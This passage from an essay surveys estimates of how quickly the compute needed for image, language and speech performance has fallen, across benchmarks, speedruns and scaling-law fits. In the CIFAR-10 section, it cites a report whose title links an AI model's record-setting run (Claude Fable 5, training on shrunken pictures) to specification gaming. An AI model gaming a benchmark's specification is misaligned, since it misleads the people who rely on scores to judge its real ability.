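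An operation count also leaves out two things that speed up training. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and networks can often be trained with them, but an operation counts as one at any precision. Software has also become better at keeping chips busy, so they run closer to their theoretical top speed.

The dollar cost of training depends on both the number of operations and the price of each one. DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, asked entrants to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, roughly ResNet-50's level, as quickly or cheaply as possible. Howard (2018) describes one entry in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*. The organisers' own starting entry had cost $2,323, and Hernandez and Brown report that competitors cut this to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four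 years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost at over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Most of that fall must have come at the start, since going from $12.60 to $5 is only a factor of 2.5. Much of the early saving probably came from cheaper cloud computing, fuller use of the chips, and a starting entry that nobody had tried to make cheap.

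### The compute needed to run a finished network

Moravec's thresholds are for the compute needed to run a system, so the 44-fold fall in training compute doesn't apply to them directly. Hernandez and Brown also looked, more briefly, at the number of operations needed to classify one picture. A version of ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations after five years, which means the number halved about every 15 months. EfficientNet-b0, fully trained, matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer after three and a half years, halving about every 13 months. These rates are close to the rate for training, although each comes from a single pair of networks.

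The network that needs the least compute to match AlexNet's accuracy depends on whether the forecast is about training the network or running it. EfficientNet-b0 takes the least compute to train to that level, but running it takes about half as many operations as running AlexNet, far more than an eighteenth. The ShuffleNets are small and take few operations to run, but they need several times as many passes over the training data to reach the same accuracy.

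Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, held running compute roughly constant and compared accuracy. AlexNet scores 56.5% top-1 with 1.42 billion operations per picture. MobileNet reached 70.6% in 2017 and a version of MobileNetV2 reached 74.7% in 2018, each with slightly fewer operations than AlexNet. In 2019 EfficientNet-B1, one size up from b0, reached 79.1% with 1.40 billion. The share of wrong first guesses had therefore fallen by half in seven years with no increase in running compute. (This 79.1% is top-1 accuracy, and its match with AlexNet's top-5 figure is a coincidence.)

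Their count for AlexNet is nearly twice Hernandez and Brown's 0.77 billion, apparently because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Ratios between networks hold under either convention, but a forecast stated in FLOP could pass under one and fail under the other.

Extra training can substitute for compute at run time. NoisyStudent-B1, another network in the same comparison, has the same design as EfficientNet-B1 and uses the same compute per picture, but its developers trained it on additional pictures, and it scores 81.5%. Desislavov and colleagues also found that the most accurate network of a given year tends to use a lot of compute, and that within a couple of years another network reaches similar accuracy with much less. The leader in 2021 scored 90.2% and used 1,040 billion operations per picture, over 700 times AlexNet's figure. Someone who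 scored a forecast on the day of a new record would find a far higher compute requirement than someone who waited two years.

### An estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the decline without retraining anything. They took published ImageNet results, from a dataset built around 124 models, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's top-1 accuracy *P* from its year, its training compute and the number of pictures it learned from. Without the noise term, it is

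$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad C = a + b\,(\text{year} - 2012) + c\,\ln(\text{compute})$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *D* has the same form as *C* with data in place of compute. Each year that passes adds *b* to *C*. Multiplying the compute by *k* adds *c* ln *k*. A year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

$$k = e^{b/c}$$

The central estimates are *b* = 0.159 and *c* = 0.154, which give a *k* of about 2.8 and a halving time of about eight months. Repeating the fit on many random resamplings of the data gave an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

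Over seven years, halving the compute needed every nine months gives a gain of about 650, compared with 44 for the 16-month halving time of Hernandez and Brown. The slow end of the interval implies a gain of about 10 over the same period, and the fast end a gain of more than a million. Since 16 months lies well inside the interval, the two studies don't contradict each other, and we can't determine from the regression alone whether the true figure is nearer 44 or 650.

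Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons for getting a shorter halving time than Hernandez and Brown. One of them, that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, can't be the main explanation. They argue that early networks could reach this accuracy with a little more compute, which left later methods less room to show their advantage, so a harder target would show a faster decline in the compute needed. But their own fitted formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level, so the two studies' results differ even at the easy target. Hernandez and Brown also found almost the same halving time at ResNet-50's level as at AlexNet's.

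The other reason Erdil and Besiroglu give is software that makes chips run faster, such as improved libraries for the standard calculations. They argue that their method captures these improvements and that retraining old networks with modern software hides them. This may explain a little of the gap. A better library performs the same operations in less time, so it doesn't change the operation count. It can affect the regression only through models whose compute they inferred from training time, by multiplying the hours by the chip's top speed and an assumed rate of use, often 30%.

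Other differences between the studies may matter as much. Hernandez and Brown stopped training each network partway through a run designed for a higher accuracy, whereas the regression uses each network at the scale and accuracy its developers intended. The regression leaves out networks that came from architecture search, which would exclude EfficientNet, the source of the 44-fold estimate. It also treats any improvement over time that compute and data don't explain as algorithmic, and assumes that this improvement is steady. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their data are too sparse to test this assumption.

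They also divided the accuracy improvement among its causes. Each cause's share depends on the order in which the causes are added, so they averaged over all the orders, a method known as Shapley values. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and more compute for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later network, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Overall, they judge that algorithms and compute mattered about equally, much as Grace found across her six fields.

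### Speed records after 2022

Nobody seems to have published a later ImageNet series of this kind. For some years, the industry benchmark MLPerf Training recorded the time needed to train a network to a fixed ImageNet accuracy. In the version described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, the reference network was ResNet-50 and the target was 75.9%. The results reflect hardware more than algorithms, because they come from training much the same network on ever larger and faster machines. MLPerf had dropped the test by version 5.1. NVIDIA, which makes the chips behind many of the results, lists seven models for that version, including one that detects objects in images but none that classifies ImageNet photographs.

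A competition on a smaller test, CIFAR-10, has continued into 2026. The test consists of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. Enthusiasts compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on it in the shortest time on one graphics chip. That target matches the accuracy once reported for a person on this test, according to Jordan (2024), *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*.

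On an NVIDIA A100 chip, the best method of 2019 would take about 10.4 seconds. The record was 6.3 seconds in 2023 and 3.29 in Jordan's paper. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports later times of 2.59 seconds for a newer version of Jordan's program, 1.98 for one from the company Hiverge, and 1.83 for a version that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced by starting training on shrunken pictures.

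Training time fell from 10.4 to 1.83 seconds in about seven years, a factor of 5.7, or a halving every two years and nine months. That is half as fast as the decline Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet, partly because the 2019 method came out of a speed competition, whereas AlexNet, the ImageNet baseline, wasn't built to train quickly. Training time can also fall without any reduction in operations. Jordan cut it from 3.83 to 3.29 seconds by compiling the program to run more efficiently on the chip, and both versions perform the same 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

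Jordan's paper also breaks the saving down step by step. The baseline network took 18.3 seconds to train. Setting the first layer in advance, from the statistics of small patches of the training pictures, cut that to 8.0. A simpler starting point for the other layers brought it to 6.8, and two changes to how the program updates the weights brought it to 4.6. Jordan then ran the trained network on six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each test picture and averaged the results. This raised accuracy enough to shorten training to 4.2 seconds, but classifying a picture now took six passes through the network instead of two. The last change was to mirror each picture in every second epoch instead of at random, which reduced repeats in the training data.

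For most of these changes, Jordan found that the number of epochs saved was about the same whether the change was added to the slow baseline or removed from the fast final version, so the savings add rather than multiply. If the same holds for larger networks, multiplying the gains that different researchers report will overstate the total.

The records also depend heavily on the target accuracy. Compared with Jordan's version for 94% accuracy, the 95% version uses four times as many operations and the 96% version uses twenty times as many.

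### Gains before the first success

All these measurements start from a network that already worked. AlexNet was more accurate than any earlier program, and its developers must have had better methods than their predecessors to achieve that with the compute they had. Hernandez and Brown argue that this earlier efficiency gain, which their method can't measure, was probably larger than the 44-fold gain that followed.

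Hernandez and Brown suggest that the 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, because it leaves out the gain that AlexNet itself represented when it appeared. To measure that gain, they imagine scaling up an older program with more compute, weights and data, but no new ideas, until it matches AlexNet's accuracy. The gain is the compute this would take divided by the compute AlexNet used. They suggest that a new capability might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. In the board game Go, for example, they estimate that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, might have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play as well. Further back, the only available method is brute-force search through every possibility. For most interesting tasks that would take more compute than anyone could ever build, so the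 gain measured from there is astronomically large.

The brute-force part of the argument is true, but almost any method is astronomically better than brute force, so the comparison doesn't show how fast methods were improving in the ten years before AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown accept that some of these numbers would have little meaning, and recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

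CIFAR-10 offers some indirect evidence. Jordan notes that the best method of 2011 reached only 80.5% accuracy and used 26 times as many operations as his own program uses to reach 94%. The 2011 method would have needed still more to reach 94%, if it could have got there at all, so the compute needed for that accuracy must have fallen more than 26-fold between 2011 and 2024. This is a low minimum, since halving every 16 months over those thirteen years would give a reduction of more than 800-fold. The figure also combines the years before anyone reached 94% with the years after, so we can't tell from it which period had faster gains.

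Erdil and Besiroglu cite a test that goes back further. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had used in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits, then added modern techniques one at a time. The error rate fell by more than half with no extra compute or data. Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer type of network, with the same compute as the 1989 network, but it did badly. So some modern methods would have helped in 1989, while others help only on larger machines. Again, the test shows a real gain but doesn't measure how much extra compute the old network would have needed to reach the same accuracy.

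There is also evidence that progress can be fastest just after a first success. The first program to do something is often wasteful, because its developers only needed it to work. The cost of reaching DAWNBench's ImageNet target fell by a factor of 184 in under a year, though only part of that came from better algorithms. Desislavov and colleagues found that networks matching record-setting ones with much less compute appeared within a couple of years. PC chess programs soon overtook Deep Blue with far less hardware. If early waste is common, removing it accounts for some of the gain measured after a first success, and progress in those years needn't be slower than before.

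The size of the earlier gain also depends on the reference algorithm. AlexNet and LeCun's 1989 network were both convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The gain in 2012 might be moderate relative to a scaled-up version of LeCun's design, but enormous relative to the rival methods of 2011, which relied on hand-designed features. A direct test would train each of these older methods on ImageNet with steadily more compute until it matched AlexNet or stopped improving. If one of them levelled off below 79.1%, no amount of compute would have been enough, so the gain over that method would have no finite value.

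## How fast is the compute requirement falling for speech and language?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Large models cost too much for outsiders to retrain, and their developers often don't publish how they made them, so researchers can't easily repeat for language what Hernandez and Brown did for ImageNet.

Instead, they fit a formula to the published results of many models, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for images, and attribute any improvement that compute and data don't explain to better methods.

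### A formula for ten years of models

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compiles results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. It measures performance by loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it 1/20 would have a loss of about 3. The loss was measured on text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank.

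In the version of the formula they preferred, the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

where *N* is the number of weights in the model, *D* is the number of tokens it learned from, and *Y* is the year. The two fractions describe how the loss falls when a model gets more weights or more text. The exponentials describe how it falls as the years pass with both held fixed. A year of progress in using text is then worth as much as multiplying *D* by

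$$e^{b/\beta}$$

and the same goes for *N*, with *a* and α.

Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, so reductions in the two multiply. Suppose better methods halve the weights a model needs every 24 months and the text it needs every 12 months. After two years, the model needs half the weights and a quarter of the text, and therefore an eighth of the compute. This is equivalent to halving the compute every eight months.

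Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute a language model needs to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The requirement therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

The study is also the source of a much-quoted gain of 22,000-fold, for the years 2014 to 2023. That number is much less certain than the halving time, because nine years of compounding magnify any error in the rate. A halving time of exactly 8.4 months gives only about 7,400 over nine years, and the ends of the interval give about 190 and 17 million. (The 22,000 seems to rest on a slightly faster rate, 7.8 months, from pooling the ten best versions of the formula.)

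No one observed this gain, either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation and say that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. That is unsurprising, since nobody in 2014 trained a model with enough compute for the comparison. But they also warn that their results don't show that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one. Some improvements may help only at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues.

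A few gains over shorter periods can be compared with the long-run rate. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and this network design replaced recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the switch alone reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. They also cite Hernandez and Brown's comparison for English-to-French translation, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61 times less compute. The compute requirement therefore halved every six months, but this rate is based on only two systems, one from before an unusually large improvement and one from after it.

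Training compute grew even faster than efficiency, rising about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu had found a more even split between compute and efficiency.

### When the best labs choose how much compute to use

The formula assumes that every laboratory in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is false, and that the error matters because laboratories choose how much compute and text to use after seeing how well their methods work.

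If the laboratories with the best methods train on less text because they can beat their rivals without more, their models will do about as well as models trained on far more text, and the formula will underestimate how much extra text helps. The formula converts each year's improvement into the amount of extra text that would have produced it, so underestimating the benefit of text makes the measured gain too large. If the best laboratories instead use the most text, the measured gain will be too small. Whitfill says it is hard to know which is true.

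One piece of evidence suggests the estimated gain is too large. Experiments that vary the amount of text and keep the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04 from their data. The rate of progress is *b* divided by β, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that they overstated the rate by a factor of about nine.

This ninefold correction applies to the growth rate, so it divides the number of halvings by nine. The corrected gain is therefore about 3 (the ninth root of 22,000), not 2,400 (a ninth of 22,000). The halving time rises from 8.4 months to more than six years.

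A threefold gain in nine years is hard to believe when translation improved 61-fold in three. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a wide-ranging multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates that this amounts to a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain per year.

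Whitfill didn't present the factor of nine as a finding, and noted that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. His simulations show how large the bias could be. When the true growth rate is 45% a year, the formula gives 93% if the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset is −0.5, and 16.5% if it is +0.5. These figures are only illustrative because they depend on an assumption about how much laboratories differ.

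Later in 2025, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, put the rate at about 3.5 times a year, close to the figure Whitfill had criticised. So the objection is a reason to widen the error bars on the 2024 estimate, not to divide it by nine. Ho accepts this in the essay, where he calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also gives a new interval for the 2024 study of 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated from updated data.

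### From loss to tests of ability

Forecasts about matching people concern tasks that people do, and achieving a low loss on Wikipedia isn't one of them. Benchmarks, which test ability, are closer to what a forecaster has in mind. But new models reach the top of most benchmarks within a year or two, which is too short to measure a trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, rather as Elo ratings place players who have never met. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty, and the difference between them predicts the score. They then assumed that, for a model trained with *F* operations,

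$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b/k}$$

To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within one family, which a company trains with the same methods and data. This avoids much of Whitfill's problem, because differences between laboratories can't affect the comparison. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell about sixfold a year.

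Only three model families had enough public data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. Data from the second Llama family imply that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 4 a year, while data from LLaMA 3.1 imply a factor of 20. Including the statistical error in each estimate, the range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

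Other ways of analyzing the same data change the estimate about as much. Estimating *k* from all models at once, instead of within families, gives a fall in the compute requirement by a factor of 2.7 a year. Fitting compute and date together in a single regression gives a factor of 20. The first method probably understates progress because larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the gain from better methods is attributed to compute. The second has the familiar problem that compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

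### Catching up with a level already reached

All of these formulas estimate a general rate. To score a compute threshold, we need to know specifically how quickly others reach the stated level of performance with less compute once a program has reached it.

Aaron Scher calls this catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is how much further better methods can push the best models. Catch-up may well be faster because later developers know that the level can be reached, may know how the first team did it, and can train on text that the first model wrote.

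The rate of decline has a large effect on a forecast's score. A threshold that is exactly right on the day of the first success will be 9 times too high two years later if the requirement falls threefold a year, 256 times too high if it falls sixteenfold, and 3,600 times too high if it falls sixtyfold.

Scher's method needs no formula for how compute produces capability:

1. Take a level of performance, such as a score of 30 on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the company Artificial Analysis.
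2. Find the first model in the data to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.
3. Fit a line through these record holders, which gives the yearly fall in compute for that level.
4. Repeat for other levels, and average the results.

Among about 80 models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall in required compute across levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60.

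The rates for single score levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year because each trend line has only a few points. The highest rate is for a score of 45. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach it, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute, by Scher's estimate, but methods did not improve that much in a week. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same approach in an appendix and judged it unreliable. Their rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold. They point out that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used a fifth of the compute, which would be a yearly rate of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

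The method also picks out the lowest compute figure at each level. Most of those figures are outsiders' estimates, so a model with underestimated compute will set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year because of a few wrong entries.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in the comments that the result depended on two wasteful models, Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thought the method overstates catch-up, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into the training text. Recent models also use more compute per answer, which training compute doesn't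 include. But he agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and performed better. This implies that the compute requirement fell at least 40-fold a year, but the estimate again relies on one pair of models.

Scher and Shah ended up making similar predictions. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that the least training compute used to reach 65 would fall 20-fold by 29 September 2026, to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and Shah predicted a 13-fold fall, to 3 × 10²³. Settling the predictions takes care because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the benchmarks in its index, and a score of 65 on a later version is a different level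 of performance.

The main estimates are as follows:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of task a model can complete | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up on the Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2–200× |
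| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, all training included | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable because the last two are personal judgments with 80% confidence. Scher's is centred on a best guess of 20. Work in 2026 hasn't narrowed the ranges. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still gives 3 to 60 times a year and cites these same authors.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The higher ones also include some of the gain from post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Post-training can raise a benchmark score a lot with little compute. The estimates also cover different years, and progress may have sped up. For a threshold set as a test score, a reasonable central guess is that the compute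 requirement falls about tenfold a year, but it wouldn't be surprising if that were off by several times in either direction.

### A small model on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids both the guesswork about compute and the changing tests. Jordan, whose CIFAR-10 program appeared above, started this public contest in 2024. Entrants train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The starting program took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was about three minutes, a 15-fold drop in eight months.

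That is faster than all but the highest yearly rate in the table. As with the CIFAR-10 records, though, some of the gain came from running operations faster, by keeping chips busier and using lower-precision arithmetic. The starting program was also a teaching example that nobody had tuned for speed, so the rate in the first months is a poor guide to later years, as it was with DAWNBench.

### How much of the gain is better data?

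A model can need less compute because its developers found a better method or because they trained it on better text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula they used can't separate these two causes.

Better text clearly matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which NVIDIA trained models of the same size, 8 billion weights, on a trillion tokens from each of three public collections of web text. The compute was the same each time, about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The average score over ten benchmarks was 53.2 with one collection, 57.0 with another and 60.1 with the third. That difference of 7 points is larger than the gain from the change in network design that the paper was written to test. (It can't be converted into a compute factor without knowing how many points extra compute would have bought.)

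Ho argues in an essay for Epoch AI that data may explain most of the measured progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after GPT-2, should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two networks' designs don't seem different enough to explain such a large gain. Over the same period, developers moved from training on raw web pages to training on text they filter, rewrite or generate to teach particular skills, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data.

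The most extreme case is distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. That cuts the requirement by a factor of about 30 for someone who already has BERT, but someone starting from nothing has to train BERT first and so needs 103% of BERT's training compute.

But distillation doesn't seem to be driving the trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate and found that the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, compared with fivefold when they included them. This test is weak because companies often don't disclose which models they distilled. Ho isn't convinced by the numbers, and thinks that data and the growing benefit of some methods at larger scale both contribute.

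A better training method is likely to help with many tasks, whereas text written to teach mathematics may do little for anything else. If much of the decline comes from data, the compute requirement will have fallen most for the tasks that developers collected data for, which are often the ones in the benchmarks. A rate of decline measured on benchmarks would then be too high for a task that nobody has been working on.

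### What prices say about running compute

Every language estimate so far is for training compute, whereas Moravec's thresholds are for running compute. Companies that sell access to language models rarely say how much compute an answer takes, but they publish prices, and the price of a fixed level of performance is a rough guide to the compute it requires.

Scher found that the price per token for a given score on the Intelligence Index fell 37-fold a year at the median level and 82-fold in the weighted average. He also cites an OpenAI estimate of 40-fold a year and an Epoch analysis that found rates of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold at three levels of performance.

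But newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold and the model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the answer only halves. In Scher's pair of Qwen models, the newer one took a tenth of the compute to train but costs more to use, because it writes far more tokens at a similar price per token.

Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. Scher reports that, by this measure, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

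Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when sellers accept smaller profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps the price near the cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

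The best available estimate is that the compute needed to run language models falls threefold a year, well below the catch-up rates for training. But this estimate is inferred from prices, which can fall even when the number of operations doesn't. For example, sellers can lower their cost per answer by serving more customers at once on each chip.

### Speech

There is much less evidence for speech. Nobody seems to have published a speech series like the one for AlexNet. Such a series would fix a word error rate, the share of words that a program gets wrong on a standard set of recordings, and track the least compute needed to reach it each year.

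The closest work is *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol. They found that the loss of an acoustic model, the part of a speech recogniser that processes sound, falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the model and its training set grow. Such a curve shows how much one method improves with more compute. With a second curve for an older method, we could read off the efficiency gain between the two at any level of performance.

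Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite this work, along with Karpathy's, as evidence that older designs can be more efficient than the transformer at small scale. This is a reason not to apply the rate of efficiency gains in text to speech. Moravec's threshold for speech is so low that a recogniser small enough to meet it might gain nothing from the transformer, the design that helped large language models most.

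A tester could use the chess method to measure the decline directly. They would run smaller and smaller versions of a current speech recogniser until the transcripts were no better than those of Sphinx II on the same recordings, then count the instructions needed for each second of speech. Sphinx II ran on a 1992 workstation, so even a slow modern phone has enough computing power for the experiment.

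## Does one rate of decline hold at every level of performance?

In chess, images and language, the measured gain in efficiency varied with the rating, accuracy or score that the tester chose. This suggests that dividing an old compute threshold by a single figure for the efficiency gained since the forecast can give the wrong correction. Whether one multiplier is enough depends on how quickly each method improves with more compute.

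### When one multiplier is enough

The loss of a neural network tends to fall as a power of its training compute. Some of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. If we subtract that floor, the part that remains, the reducible loss *L*, roughly follows

$$L_{\text{old}} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = b\,C^{-\beta}$$

where *C* is compute, *a* and *b* set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how steeply it falls. Solving for *C* gives the compute that each method needs to reach a target *L*:

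$$C_{\text{old}} = \left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad C_{\text{new}} = \left(\frac{b}{L}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \frac{a^{1/\alpha}}{b^{1/\beta}}\left(\frac{1}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha - 1/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same for every target, so one multiplier corrects every threshold. If β is larger than α, the gain grows as the target gets harder.

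For example, take *a* = *b* = 1, with α = 1/4 and β = 1/3:

| Target (reducible loss) | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 1,000 |

Both methods are the same in every row. But someone who used the tenfold gain measured at the easy target to correct a forecast about the hardest one would set the threshold 100 times too high.

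At any one level of performance the gain is still a single number, so we can correct a threshold with a gain measured at its own level, but not with one measured at another level. This seriously restricts how we can correct a list like Moravec's, whose entries run from 1 MIPS to 100 million MIPS.

### LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured the exponents for two generations of language model, the Transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), which was the leading kind of recurrent network before the Transformer. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each type at a range of sizes. For each type, they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted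 a power law.

The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute ratio by about 18.

The 7.9 is more reliable than the 29, although comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 5.9. The 29 seems to depend on extending the LSTM's curve a little beyond the data. At six operations per weight per token, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ operations to train, but the fitted curve doesn't fall to 2.5 until about 8 × 10¹⁷.

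Most of the other inventions they tested made little difference to the slope. They built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four improvements made since 2017, and its exponent was 0.089, so its curve runs almost parallel to the modern Transformer's. If the small difference in exponents is real, the gap between the two Transformers would double between these experiments and the large models of 2023, which is minor compared with the growth in the LSTM's gap. Changing the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, also had little effect on the slope. One multiplier is a reasonable correction for improvements like these.

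However, the multiplier has to cover all the improvements together. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the four improvements one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9. They suggest that parts of a design suit each other, so putting one old part into a modern network does more damage than that part did in its original setting.

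A gain can also shrink with scale before it grows. Developers divide training compute between a bigger model and more text. A recipe that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 used most of any extra compute to enlarge the model, while the "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 increased model size and text about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute a developer saves by switching from the first recipe to the second. The formula gives a 2.6-fold saving at 10¹⁶ FLOP, no saving at 10¹⁹, a 3.4-fold saving at 10²² and about an 18-fold saving at 10²⁴. They add that it is unclear which recipe many developers followed.

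### From under 100 to 3,360

At the scale of the experiments, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at about 76-fold. They multiply the measured 7.9-fold gain by three estimates from other research: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network processes each token), 3 for better text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The 22,000-fold gain usually quoted for language models is almost 300 times larger.

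They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360. So most of the gap between 76 and 22,000 may come from measuring at different scales, leaving a factor of 6.5 for better data and whatever else they missed.

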